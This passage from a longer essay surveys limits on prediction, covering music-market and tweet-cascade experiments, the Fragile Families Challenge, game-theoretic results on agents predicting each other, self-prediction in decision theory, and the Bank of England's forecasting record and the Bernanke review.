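In both experiments, the most popular songs got a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Someone running the site could therefore have predicted that displaying download counts would make the market more unequal, but not how it would affect a particular song of middling quality.

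Salganik and colleagues conclude that there are "inherent limits" on predicting such outcomes, whatever a forecaster's skill or information. That seems slightly too strong. The worlds had the same songs and statistically similar participants, so knowing more about the songs or the population would not have helped. But different people arrived in each world, in a different order, and a forecaster who knew each person's taste and time of arrival might have done much better. Nobody has that information in advance, so Sunstein's point about chance encounters applies here.

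The increase from the first experiment to the second is also harder to interpret than the difference between the worlds and the independent group. Listing songs by popularity strengthened the social signal, but it also put the most popular songs where people looked first. The share of female participants also rose from 36% to 74%, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

The measure of unpredictability stayed fairly stable as more people took part, which suggests that the worlds separated early and then remained about equally far apart. A later experiment, *Leading the Herd astray*, tested whether an early push lasts. In a music market with 12,207 participants, the researchers inverted the songs' displayed popularity, so that unpopular songs looked popular and vice versa. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but this did not hold for the market as a whole.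 This result is closer to the bank than to Aaronson's butterfly, because a deliberate early signal changed how most of the songs eventually did.

### Predicting how far a tweet will spread

Music Lab was small and artificial. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues looked for similar limits in 852 million real tweets from February 2015, all containing links to popular websites. They tried to predict how many retweets each one would get, using only information available before it was posted.

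They scored their models with R², which compares a forecaster's mean squared error with that of someone who always predicts the average:

R² = 1 − (forecaster's error / error from predicting the average)

A perfect forecaster has an R² of 1, and one who does no better than always predicting the average outcome has an R² of 0. For yes-or-no outcomes, R² is a rescaled Brier score. In the announcement example, the forecaster who looked only at whether an announcement had gone out would have an R² of about 0.05.

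The best model reached 0.48. The average success of the user's earlier tweets predicted almost as well on its own as all the information combined, while the tweet's content predicted almost nothing. However, the models used only crude measures of content, such as the website, its category and the topic of the linked page's title. A model that could interpret the full page, including its humor, might find content more useful for prediction.

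To find out how much of the remaining error was chance, Martin and colleagues simulated 8 billion cascades (chains of people passing something on) in an artificial network of 7 million users. Each user who received a message passed it to each neighbour with a fixed probability. The forecaster knew exactly who had started each cascade and how infectious the message was. With this information, R² was 0.93 when all messages were equally infectious, but only 0.60 when infectiousness varied by 15% from message to message. R² probably fell because the more infectious messages sometimes produce very large cascades, whose size is especially hard to predict. Errors in estimating infectiousness lowered R² further.

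These ceilings assume that people pass messages on at random. If a friend's decision to retweet depends on something a better-informed forecaster could know, some of what the simulation treats as chance is really missing information. R² is also sensitive to rare extremes, and coarser questions can be much easier to answer. Fewer than 3% of the cascades in the real data reached 10 retweeting users, so a forecast that a given tweet will not spread that far is right more than 97% of the time. But for an agent trying to avoid harm, most of the danger probably comes from the few tweets that do spread that far.

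Poor forecasts of single cascades can still be well calibrated. Martin and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Eytan Bakshy and three co-authors in which average predicted and actual sizes matched almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98, while the R² for individual cascades was only about 0.34. A company that sent thousands of messages could have relied on those forecasts for its total reach, but not for the reach of any one message.

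Forecasts improve once a cascade is under way. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014), Cheng and colleagues found that when people reshared a photo on Facebook, the cascade's further growth became more predictable as the researchers observed more of its reshares. Martin and colleagues call this use of early data "peeking". It doesn't help an agent decide whether to post something, because there are no reshares yet, but it could help the agent decide whether to delete or correct a post that has begun to spread.

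### Predicting how families' lives turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge, the contest Sunstein relies on, tested predictions about individual lives rather than popularity. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that the 160 teams received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams also saw how half of the families were doing when the child was 15. For the other half, they had to predict six outcomes: the child's grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship and any eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

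The best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). Sunstein's phrase "only slightly better" than chance is fair for job loss but somewhat harsh for grades and hardship. A model with just four variables did almost as well as the winners. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, along with the same outcome, or something close to it, when the child was nine.

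The teams used widely different methods, yet their forecasts were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and they all predicted poorly for the same families. For eviction, job loss and job training, the large errors were for the families who experienced the event. A housing charity using these forecasts would have rated many of the families about to lose their homes as low risk.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, explain such failures by splitting the expected squared error into two parts. If X is everything recorded about a child, Y the child's later grades and f(X) the forecast, then

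expected squared error = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The first term, the "irreducible error", measures how much the grades of children with identical records vary around their average. The second, the "learning error", measures how far the forecast is from that average. A better algorithm can reduce only the learning error.

To find out where the irreducible error came from, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families. Some causes arose after the data used for the forecasts had been collected. Bella (the children's names are pseudonyms) did well until her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Charles averaged 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, against a forecast of 3.15. In the term for which the study recorded his grades, he was attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered once his mother made him work upstairs.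 Other causes were present earlier, but the survey had missed them or recorded them too coarsely. On the survey, Hennessey could say only that she was "not very close" to her mother, who at times threw her out of the house.

Interviews of this kind can make an outcome look more inevitable than it was, because people already know what happened. Other children lose a parent and keep their grades up. But the examples do show that "irreducible" means irreducible *with these records*. Someone forecasting a month before the grades came out would have known about both the death and the basement. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) similarly attributes the low scores partly to the long gap between the data and the outcomes, during which shocks go unobserved.

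Recording more about each child would reduce the irreducible error but could increase the learning error. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, and the teams had grades for only 2,121 children to learn from. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that would have solved the problem, since the children's circumstances included details as particular as a mentor from another state and a landlord who built a gym in the basement.

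### Have newer models and data raised the ceiling?

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 suggest that poor predictions were not limited to the Challenge. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) extended the approach from six outcomes to hundreds, with thousands of models trained for each outcome and millions in all. The results were generally poor, so the Challenge's organisers probably had not just picked six unusually difficult outcomes.

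*Births are difficult to predict* (2026) addresses the shortage of cases. In its contest, researchers predicted who in the Netherlands would have a child within three years, half the Challenge's six-year gap. They could use government records on the whole target population of about 6 million people and detailed survey answers from a much smaller group, of whom 1,382 had known outcomes. Births remained hard to predict despite the millions of cases and the shorter gap, which points towards irreducible error. Missing data could still explain the result, because the full population had only administrative records, which contain little about what couples want or say to each other.

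*Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Using essays by people born in Britain in 1958, language models predicted cognitive ability and educational outcomes about as well as genetic data or experts' assessments, or better. Free text evidently contains information that a questionnaire misses. But an essay is close to a direct sample of those abilities, whereas nothing a nine-year-old writes could reveal that a parent will die four years later. Lundberg and colleagues expect exceptions of roughly this kind, where a simple early measure is a good guide to the same thing later. Better models seem to have improved predictions of lasting traits more than predictions of events.

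### Missing data, chance and chaos

A forecast can fail for different reasons, and an agent should respond differently to each. If the forecaster lacks data that somebody could have collected, the agent can collect it. If the outcome depends on chance that no data would remove, the agent can only state accurate probabilities. The system may also be chaotic in the strict sense, following fixed rules that multiply small errors at a definite rate. Better measurement then adds little to how far ahead the agent can predict, so it should act in short steps and correct itself often.

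Studies that run the same process many times can separate some of these causes. Music Lab rules out missing data about the songs, because the songs were identical in all eight worlds. The Twitter simulation rules out missing data altogether, but the chance it measures was built into it. The Fragile Families data cannot separate missing data from chance, because each child grew up only once. Sara McLanahan, one of the Challenge's organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020), the university's school of public affairs, that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. She thought it too early to say which.

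None of these studies tested for chaos. To do so, researchers would have to start a society twice from almost the same state and measure how fast the two versions diverged. AI Impacts thinks markets probably involve some chaos, but acknowledges that chaos is hard to prove in complicated systems and that even in brain recordings it is usually hard to tell from noise. The agent cannot use the formula for T to work out how many days ahead it can predict a rumour, because nobody has measured λ for rumours.

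It would be easier to measure how accuracy changes with how far ahead a forecast looks, and this would give a clue about whether chaos or pure chance is limiting prediction. Weather forecasts are good for tomorrow and get steadily worse after that, as expected in a chaotic system, whereas a forecast of a coin toss is no better a second before the toss than a year before. The Challenge tested predictions only at a gap of six years, so it could not show such a pattern. An agent that sends many announcements could look for the pattern by forecasting the staff's reaction an hour, a day and a week ahead and comparing the errors.

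## Two players trying to predict each other

Rivals often try to be unpredictable, unlike the music fans and families in the previous section. A negotiator or a goalkeeper does worse if the other side knows what they will do, and each side is trying to predict the other.

Matching pennies is the simplest game of this kind. Anna and Ben each show heads or tails at the same moment. Anna wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. If Anna knows that Ben shows heads with probability q, she wins with probability q by showing heads and 1 − q by showing tails, so she can win more than half the time unless q is exactly 1/2. If Ben alternates, he loses every round once she notices. If he tosses a fair coin instead, he wins half the time whatever Anna does. When both toss fair coins, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the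 only one in the game.

### Learning from a grain of truth

Suppose Anna and Ben play the same game every day. Each starts with beliefs about the other's strategy and updates them by Bayes' rule. A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each move after any history of play. Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that if each player's beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually use, the players' forecasts of future play become accurate in the long run. If the players also maximise their own expected payoffs, they end up playing in line with a Nash equilibrium.

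To learn to predict Ben's moves, Anna only needs to give his real strategy some positive weight w, however small. Her beliefs then assign any sequence of his moves at least w times its true probability. Under the logarithmic score, her total expected loss exceeds that of someone who knew Ben's strategy from the start by at most ln(1/w), however long they play. For w = 1/1000, that limit is about 6.9. Because the limit holds over infinitely many rounds, her expected extra loss over all the remaining rounds shrinks toward zero as they play.

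Economists call this small weight a grain of truth. It is hard to guarantee because Ben's strategy depends on his beliefs about Anna. Those beliefs must give some weight to her actual strategy, which in turn depends on her beliefs about him. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best replies of players who believe their opponents are using strategies from that set.

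It is easy to find a small set of strategies in which a player who expects the other to use one of them does best by using one too. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player believes the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. Each player's best reply is then a strategy of the same kind, so both beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give some probability to the strategy the other player actually uses. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that if just tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added to the set, the best reply may lie outside it.

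In matching pennies, a player can hold a natural belief about the opponent that rules out the opponent's actual strategy. Suppose Anna wins when the pennies match, and she and Ben each think the other is tossing a coin with an unknown bias. After some rounds, Anna puts Ben's chance of heads at 48%. Her best reply is to play tails with certainty, so she is not tossing a coin of any bias, and Ben assigns zero probability to her actual strategy. The economist John Nachbar argued in the 1990s that this difficulty is general in such games.

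### When neither knows what the other wants

Dean Foster and Peyton Young strengthened the objection in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001). They made each player slightly unsure of the other's payoffs and placed no restrictions on what the players believe or how they learn.

In Foster and Young's example, Anna and Ben each show heads or tails once a day. Ben buys Anna an ice cream if both show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. If they differ, Anna buys Ben a coke when she shows heads and crisps when she shows tails. Neither knows how much the other likes each snack. Suppose Ben has alternated for ten days and tails is next. Anna expects tails, so she plays tails. But if Ben predicts her choice correctly, he plays heads, and her forecast is wrong.

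Two good predictors could avoid this only by randomising. Yet a perfectly rational player randomises only when both moves are worth exactly the same. If Ben thinks Anna will show heads with probability 0.127, and u is the value he puts on each result, he needs

0.127 u(buy ice cream) + 0.873 u(get crisps) = 0.127 u(get coke) + 0.873 u(buy milkshake)

Ben's tastes were fixed before the game and could have been any numbers within some range. After ten days there are only finitely many possible histories, so his learning rule can produce only finitely many forecasts. The probability that his tastes exactly satisfy the equation for any of these forecasts is zero. The same is true of Anna, so each day both of them play one side with certainty. They can't both predict well, because whoever foresaw a loss would switch.

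This version assumes that the players care only about today's round, but the full theorem also covers patient players, who might follow complicated patterns. It applies to two-player games with finitely many moves, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives every move a positive probability. A small random amount, drawn once from a continuous distribution, changes each payoff, and each player sees only their own payoffs. If the players are perfectly rational, discount the future and learn only from observed moves, then for almost all payoffs at least one of them never learns to predict the other. Play also fails to come close to equilibrium.

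The proof for patient players starts from gains and losses nearly cancelling out. Either player can secure roughly zero by tossing a fair coin, so two players who predict well cannot both expect much more than that. If one were much more likely to play heads, the other would foresee it and expect a clear gain. Both must therefore randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires them to be exactly indifferent between heads and tails, and this has probability zero.

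"Learning to predict" here means getting the opponent's probabilities right on average over time, which doesn't require predicting the outcome of each random choice. The failure is not total, but according to the published abstract, forecasts differ substantially from the true probabilities "a positive fraction of the time". *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* calls the result an uncertainty principle for strategic interactions.

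If each player expects the opponent to play heads and tails as often as in the past, and chooses the best reply to that, the long-run shares of heads and tails approach the equilibrium. A spectator could then accurately predict the number of heads in a year, even while Anna and Ben keep wrongly predicting what the other will play the next day.

The argument relies heavily on *perfect* rationality. A player who doesn't mind losing a thousandth of a cent can toss a coin when the two moves are nearly equal in value. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies players of roughly this kind, whom Foster and Young's proof does not cover. They choose almost-best replies, test their hypotheses about each other against recent moves, and adopt a new hypothesis when the old one fails.

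### An oracle for mutual prediction

If Anna and Ben were computer programs, each might try to predict the other by running the other's code. Anna would simulate Ben, which would simulate Anna, and so on, so neither would ever finish.

Leike and colleagues avoid this regress with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that programs can consult while they run. It answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" The oracle says yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

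That last rule matters for a program that asks the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs whichever the oracle calls less likely. Either definite answer would be wrong, because the program would do the opposite. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and that is exactly when the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. The random answer is a fixed point, like a forecast that still comes true after it is published.

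Leike and colleagues study the set of all strategies that a program could follow with access to one shared oracle. They show that this set contains all ordinary computable strategies, as well as the best replies of players who hold beliefs over the whole set, which gives the players a grain of truth.

Knowing the opponent is still not enough if the players don't know the game. Leike and colleagues describe a repeated game of matching pennies in which Anna plays heads, heads, tails forever and Ben always plays heads, so Anna wins two thirds of the time. Either player could win every round by changing strategy, but each believes that any deviation would probably mean losing forever, so neither tries one and finds out otherwise. They may perfectly predict the moves they see and still be badly wrong about P(Y | do(a)) for the actions they avoid.

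The remedy is Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one possible world at random, weighted by its current probability, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then picks again. This makes players experiment enough that, in the long run, each one is almost certainly playing close to a best reply. An agent working with real colleagues could rarely run that many experiments, and some of them might do permanent damage.

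*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2016 paper had not correctly stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and maximise their expected payoffs. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers. The 2025 paper supplies the missing proof and extends the oracle to more than two outputs. In repeated matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads or tails with nearly equal probability, even though nothing in their reasoning requires them to randomise.

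This doesn't contradict Foster and Young. Their proof needs payoffs that can be any real number, whereas Wyeth and colleagues allow only a countable set of possibilities, so an arbitrary small change can lead outside the set. The oracle also has some freedom in assigning probabilities to programs that never stop, which is enough to make two moves exactly equal in value.

The results make different assumptions about computation. Neither Kalai and Lehrer nor Foster and Young limit how much computation the players can use, so a faster computer would not help Anna with the snacks. No computer can compute a reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of answers that eventually settles on the right one, though nobody can tell from the program when it has settled.

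The shared oracle is harder to defend than the computing power. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and see no obvious justification for it among real people, although they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. They note that for reasoners like you and me, who lack a shared oracle, it may be quite sensible to play paper against an opponent who usually plays rock, instead of randomising as the equilibrium requires.

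### Predicting one's own choice

An agent that models the world in enough detail will find itself in the model. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the resulting trouble with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about the money. Suppose it knows itself so well that it is certain it will take the five. To work out what it would get by taking the ten, it might use the usual formula for a conditional probability:

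P(outcome | ten) = P(outcome and ten) / P(ten) = 0/0

The formula gives no answer, and more thinking or learning does not change that. Agents that reason by formal logic have a related problem. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true, so an agent that has proved it will take the five can also prove "if I take the ten, I get nothing". That would give the agent a good reason to take the five, and taking it would make the "if" statement true.

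One could make the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) objects that the agent would then get a misleading answer where it previously had none. If the agent thinks it would take the ten only if its circuits were damaged, it will associate taking the ten with damage. As before, P(Y | a) differs from P(Y | do(a)) because of a hidden common cause, but here that cause, the damage, is inside the agent.

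Treating the choice as an intervention solves the five-and-ten problem because do(a) overrides whatever would normally have led to the action. It works less well when someone else has predicted the agent. If Ben has worked out how Anna decides, he would have made a different move if she had a different way of deciding, but intervening only on her move leaves his unchanged.

An agent can forecast its later choices more easily than its present one, and it needs to forecast them if it must answer its colleagues' questions after an announcement. Wyeth and colleagues apply their oracle to an agent that chooses only its next action and predicts its later actions with a model of itself. They prove that the agent's real strategy can be among the strategies covered by its self-model, which earlier work on the design had assumed without proof. The argument that such an agent will eventually act optimally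 still depends on a technical condition that nobody has proved.

### Can an agent verify its own horizon?

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that no algorithm can determine its own predictability horizon in every chaotic environment. To do so, it would have to check that its forecast stays within some tolerance for every time and every starting state. Ganguly compares this with Alan Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. He also cites Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system capable of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

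The argument is only a sketch, and it has a serious gap. The halting problem is hard because the search may never end. But Ganguly assumes that errors grow at least as fast as a known exponential, so the forecast must fail by the time T that the horizon formula gives. An agent that knew the constants in the formula would only need to check up to T. And a system that can't prove its own consistency may still be able to prove a limit on a forecasting error.

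The general conclusion that no one method works for every possible environment is probably still true, but it implies little about any particular environment. A similar limit applies to most questions about what arbitrary programs do. An agent can also estimate its horizon from its past errors, without proving anything. Ganguly favours probabilistic or external checks over absolute guarantees.

### What past behaviour reveals

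Foster and Young's players face each other in the same game forever. More often, an observer has watched an agent in one setting and wants to know what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much the observer can predict from that record. It generously assumes that the agent maximises a known measure of success and correctly understands the effects of its decisions in the old setting. The observer doesn't know the rest of the agent's world model.

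In one example, an AI chooses between two treatments, here called standard and new. In the past, 40% of patients had blood pressure at a particular level. All of them did well on the new treatment, and half did well on the standard one. The AI will now treat patients who have taken a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level. Which treatment will it prefer?

In the record, the 40% who would have had that blood pressure anyway contribute 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 to the new treatment's estimated advantage. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at that level, so the AI could believe anything about them, which adds between −0.6 and +0.6. Its estimate of the advantage could therefore lie anywhere from −0.4 to +0.8. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the record equally well. In one, the new treatment succeeds for 80% of patients and the standard one for 20%.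 In the other, the new treatment succeeds for 40% and the standard one for 80%.

If 80% of past patients had had that blood pressure, with the same success rates, the range would have been 0.2 to 0.6, and the observer could have been sure that the AI would choose the new treatment. Records from several settings narrow the range further. But Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer cannot use any record of behaviour to rule out any decision if both the observer and the AI know that something about blood pressure will change but not how.

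This affects overseers trying to predict an AI's behavior after testing it, and the same calculation applies to an AI trying to predict a person. But it describes the worst case, because it includes every world model that fits the record, even very strange ones. Someone predicting a colleague can usually assume a good deal about how the colleague thinks.

### How much of social life is like this?

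Matching pennies is an extreme case. Foster and Young extend their result to any finite game whose payoffs include normally distributed noise, but there they prove only that failure has some positive probability, because the noise can, by chance, make any game resemble matching pennies. If the noise is small and the players' interests mostly agree, that resemblance could be extremely unlikely.

Changing one rule removes the difficulty. If Anna and Ben both win whenever the coins match, each wants to be predictable. Once they have matched on heads, both have a clear reason to show heads again, even if their tastes in snacks differ slightly. People may even work to be understood. In the repeated games of the experiment *Convergence* (2012), some players became "teachers", who used their moves to shape their opponents' beliefs and steer play toward a better outcome for themselves.

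Most people also aren't the perfect maximisers the theorems describe. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, calls it "heroic" to assume that everyone is rational and understands the world clearly. Someone who always takes the same train and answers emails after lunch is easier to predict than Foster and Young's Ben, who recalculates his best reply to the forecaster every day.

An agent may be able to predict the result of its own action even when it can't predict what a determined opponent will do. Anna cannot reliably forecast Ben's next move, but she knows that if she chooses hers by tossing a fair coin, her chance of winning is exactly 1/2. The agent from the announcement example could use a similar approach when employees try to infer the company's troubles from the timing of its messages. If it sends an update every Monday whatever the news, employees can't learn anything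 about the company's finances from the timing, and the agent no longer has to guess how they would interpret it.

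## A central bank forecasting the results of its own decisions

Most people affected by a central bank plan around its decisions but don't try to outguess it. The Bank of England sets an interest rate, called Bank Rate, to try to keep inflation at 2%. When it raises the rate, borrowing costs more, households and firms spend less, and prices tend to rise more slowly, though often only after a year or more. Each decision therefore depends on a forecast of its effects. Every quarter the Bank publishes forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment for the next three years, which anyone can later compare with the official figures. Central banks have probably been publicly forecasting the results of their own actions for longer than any other kind of institution.

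Morgenstern's warning that public forecasts change the economy also applies to the Bank's forecasts, but the Bank wants this effect. If firms and workers believe that inflation will return to 2%, they set prices and wages accordingly, which helps bring it back to that level.

### Forecasts on an assumed interest rate

The Bank of England's main forecast is conditional, meaning that it takes certain developments as given, whether or not the forecasters expect them. It does not try to predict the Bank's own decisions. Ben Bernanke explains in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024) that the Bank takes the future path of Bank Rate from financial markets, and tax and spending from government announcements. Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, wrote this review at the Bank's request.

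The main forecast thus estimates what will happen if the Bank does what markets expect. The Bank has usually published a second forecast that assumes a constant interest rate. The difference between the two is the Bank's estimate of the effect of setting the rate as markets expect instead of holding it constant.

Conditional forecasts are hard to score because the condition may never come true. The Bank of England's August 2021 forecast assumed that Bank Rate would follow the path implied by markets, a rise of 0.45 percentage points. According to the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), it rose by 5.15 points between December 2021 and September 2023. Forecasters can rerun their model with the actual interest rates to see how much of the error remains, but flaws in the model they are testing also affect this correction.

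Sometimes the forecasters know that a condition is unrealistic. In February 2021 the Bank's forecasters had to assume, by convention, that the government's furlough scheme, which paid the wages of idle workers, would end on schedule. Most people expected an extension, the government soon announced one, and unemployment was lower than they had forecast.

The assumed interest rate also creates a "fixed-point problem", as Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets Bank Rate, calls it in his speech *Central reservations* (2026). If the forecast puts inflation above 2% in two or three years, traders infer that rates will have to be higher than they had assumed. Their expectations shift, and the forecast is out of date. A consistent forecast would have to assume a path for Bank Rate that traders had no reason to revise after reading the forecast.

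Taylor adds that the markets' path has been a very poor predictor of interest rates for at least 20 years, partly because it includes the extra return that investors demand for bearing risk. He thinks this has recently made the assumed path too high. With rates that high, the forecast should have shown inflation falling below 2%, so the forecasters had to assume extra spending that never came. Sweden's central bank publishes its own forecast of its interest rate instead, and Taylor thinks the Bank of England should consider doing the same. Bernanke left that question for later.

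### A relation that breaks when policy uses it

A forecaster with excellent records of inflation and unemployment may still mispredict what happens when a government starts using the relation between them to set policy. People base their decisions partly on the policy they expect, so a new policy changes the relations that economists estimated under the old one. Robert Lucas made this criticism of the economic models of the time in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), and it is known as the Lucas critique.

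Suppose that workers agree their wages a year in advance. If prices then rise faster than the workers expected, labour becomes cheap for firms, which hire more people. Unemployment u depends on inflation π and on the inflation people expected, πᵉ, all in per cent:

u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

For many years inflation varies at random around 2%, and everyone expects 2%. An economist who studies the records finds unemployment of 6% when inflation is 0%, 5% when it is 2%, and 4% when it is 4%. The equation u = 6 − 0.5π fits perfectly.

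A government that wants 4% unemployment aims for 4% inflation every year. The plan works in the first year. Then workers come to expect 4% inflation and ask for higher wages, and unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 4%. To keep unemployment at 4%, the government would need inflation two points above what people expected, which means 4% in the first year, 6% in the second and 8% in the third.

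The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Milton Friedman* (2022) compares this to easing pain with ever larger doses of narcotics. It recounts that Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps were almost alone at the end of the 1960s in predicting that the decade's neat relation between inflation and unemployment would not last. Inflation and unemployment then rose together in the 1970s.

The economist's equation correctly predicted the effect of a single surprise rise in inflation, but not the effect of a lasting policy. An experiment that raised inflation in one randomly chosen year would have misled the government in the same way, because it too would have measured the effect of a surprise. Similarly, even if an agent's P(Y | do(a)) is correct for a single action, it may not hold once the agent takes that action habitually.

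Prediction is still possible despite the critique. The first equation, which includes expectations, held throughout. A forecaster who knew that equation and how people form expectations would have foreseen the failure. Many economists have therefore tried to model people's decisions directly, either with equations for typical households and firms or with agent-based models that simulate many individuals.

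### What a thermostat's records hide

Friedman used a thermostat to illustrate another reason a central bank's own history is a poor guide to the effects of its actions. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C. Without heating, the room would be as cold as the air outside, and each unit of fuel warms it by 2°C. The furnace burns 5 units on a 10°C day and 10 units on a 0°C day. The room is at 20°C on both days, so its temperature isn't correlated with the fuel burned. Someone who saw these records but didn't know how heating works might conclude that the fuel has no effect.

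An imperfect thermostat can be even more misleading. If it makes up only 80% of the shortfall, the room is at 18°C on the mild day and 16°C on the freezing day, so burning more fuel seems to cool the room. Similarly, UK interest rates and inflation rose together for most of 2022 because the Bank was responding to inflation.

In the announcement example, adjusting for crises gave the right answer because managers had sometimes kept quiet during a crisis. But the better a controller does its job, the less we can learn about its effects from its records. Adjusting for the weather doesn't work with the perfect thermostat because it never burns 5 units on a freezing day, so there are no such days to compare with other freezing days.

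Economists therefore look for changes in interest rates that were not responses to the economy. One common method is to measure how far market interest rates move in the minutes around a central bank's announcement. That move reflects only what traders had not expected, so it can't be a response to economic news they already knew. Economists then compare what happens to prices and output after surprise rises and cuts.

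For the United States, the resulting estimates of how far industrial output falls after a surprise interest-rate rise of one percentage point range from less than 1% to more than 4%. The effects are hard to measure because the surprises are usually a few hundredths of a point and much else happens to an economy in the following two years. A surprise rise may also convince traders that the central bank has seen signs of a boom. Because of the Lucas critique, even a perfect estimate of the effects of surprises would not be enough to predict the effects of an expected policy.

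The Bank of England is still revising its estimates of how interest rates affect the economy. After the rate rises of 2021 to 2023, its staff concluded that higher rates had affected economic growth sooner, but less strongly, than in the past. An analysis of the Bank's forecasts from 2011 to 2024 suggested that the forecasts had underestimated how strongly and how quickly higher rates reduce inflation. The Bank warns that such results depend heavily on which years the researchers include.

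### The inflation of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 the Bank forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of the year and then return gradually to about 2% by the end of 2023. It peaked at 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, which was 8.2 points above the forecast for that quarter. The Bank's evaluation report gives the typical size of its errors, measured as the square root of the mean squared error:

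| How far ahead | Inflation error, 2015–19 (points) | Inflation error, 2022–25 (points) | Error of a simple extrapolation, as a multiple of the Bank's, 2015–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| One year | 0.6 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Two years | 0.6 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Three years | 0.5 | 4.8 | 1.0 |

The Bank attributes about 4 of the 8.2 points to energy prices, which soared after Russia invaded Ukraine. Staff got this figure by feeding actual energy prices into a model they had improved since 2021, so the original model might have explained less. Other import prices explain about 1 more point on the Bank's standard assumptions. Staff attribute another 2 points to firms passing on higher import costs faster and more fully than usual, but they worked this out afterwards. Taylor argues that if the Bank had known energy prices and other global factors in advance, it would have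 predicted much of the inflation. That seems fair for about 5 of the 8.2 points. The rest depended on how British firms would react, and the standard assumptions about that were wrong.

The reactions of workers and firms also explain more of what happened next. Energy prices fell faster than the Bank expected, yet inflation stayed high. Since August 2021, inflation has on average been nearly 2 percentage points higher than the Bank had forecast two years earlier. The Bank suspects that workers who had lost purchasing power won higher pay, which firms then passed on in prices. In one model, this effect added nearly 1 point to inflation in late 2023, but the Bank also thinks firms and workers may have permanently changed how they set prices and wages.

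The Bank's forecasts of economic growth since August 2021 were also about half a percentage point too low on average. In August and November 2022, for example, it predicted a prolonged fall in output that did not happen, partly because energy prices fell and the government helped households with their bills.

### What Bernanke blamed, and what the Bank changed

Bernanke blamed the errors mainly on large shocks that hardly anyone foresaw. From spring 2021 to autumn 2023, the Bank's typical error for inflation one year ahead was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for independent forecasters of UK inflation, 5.0 at the European Central Bank and 3.1 at the Bank of Canada. Unforeseeable shocks would explain why the errors were so similar, but so would mistaken ideas shared by forecasters everywhere, a possibility Bernanke leaves open.

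He was much harsher about the Bank's tools. Some software was badly out of date, and staff spent so much time producing the next forecast that they neglected the models behind it. They built each forecast by adjusting the previous one, and used their own judgement to cover up problems with the models. COMPASS, the Bank's central model, assumed that people's long-run inflation expectations stay at 2%, so inflation in the model tended to return to target. Relying on COMPASS therefore meant partly assuming that the Bank's own policy would succeed.

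Bernanke made 12 recommendations, and the Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all of them. They included replacing or thoroughly revising COMPASS, studying past errors systematically, and comparing the likely results of different interest-rate paths. Bernanke also wanted the Bank to put less emphasis on its central forecast and to publish alternative scenarios.

By early 2026 the Bank had improved how COMPASS handles energy prices, made interest rates take effect faster in the models it uses to compare policies, and published its first evaluation report under the new approach. The committee now presents the central forecast as a baseline that a majority finds reasonable, rather than as its best collective judgement.

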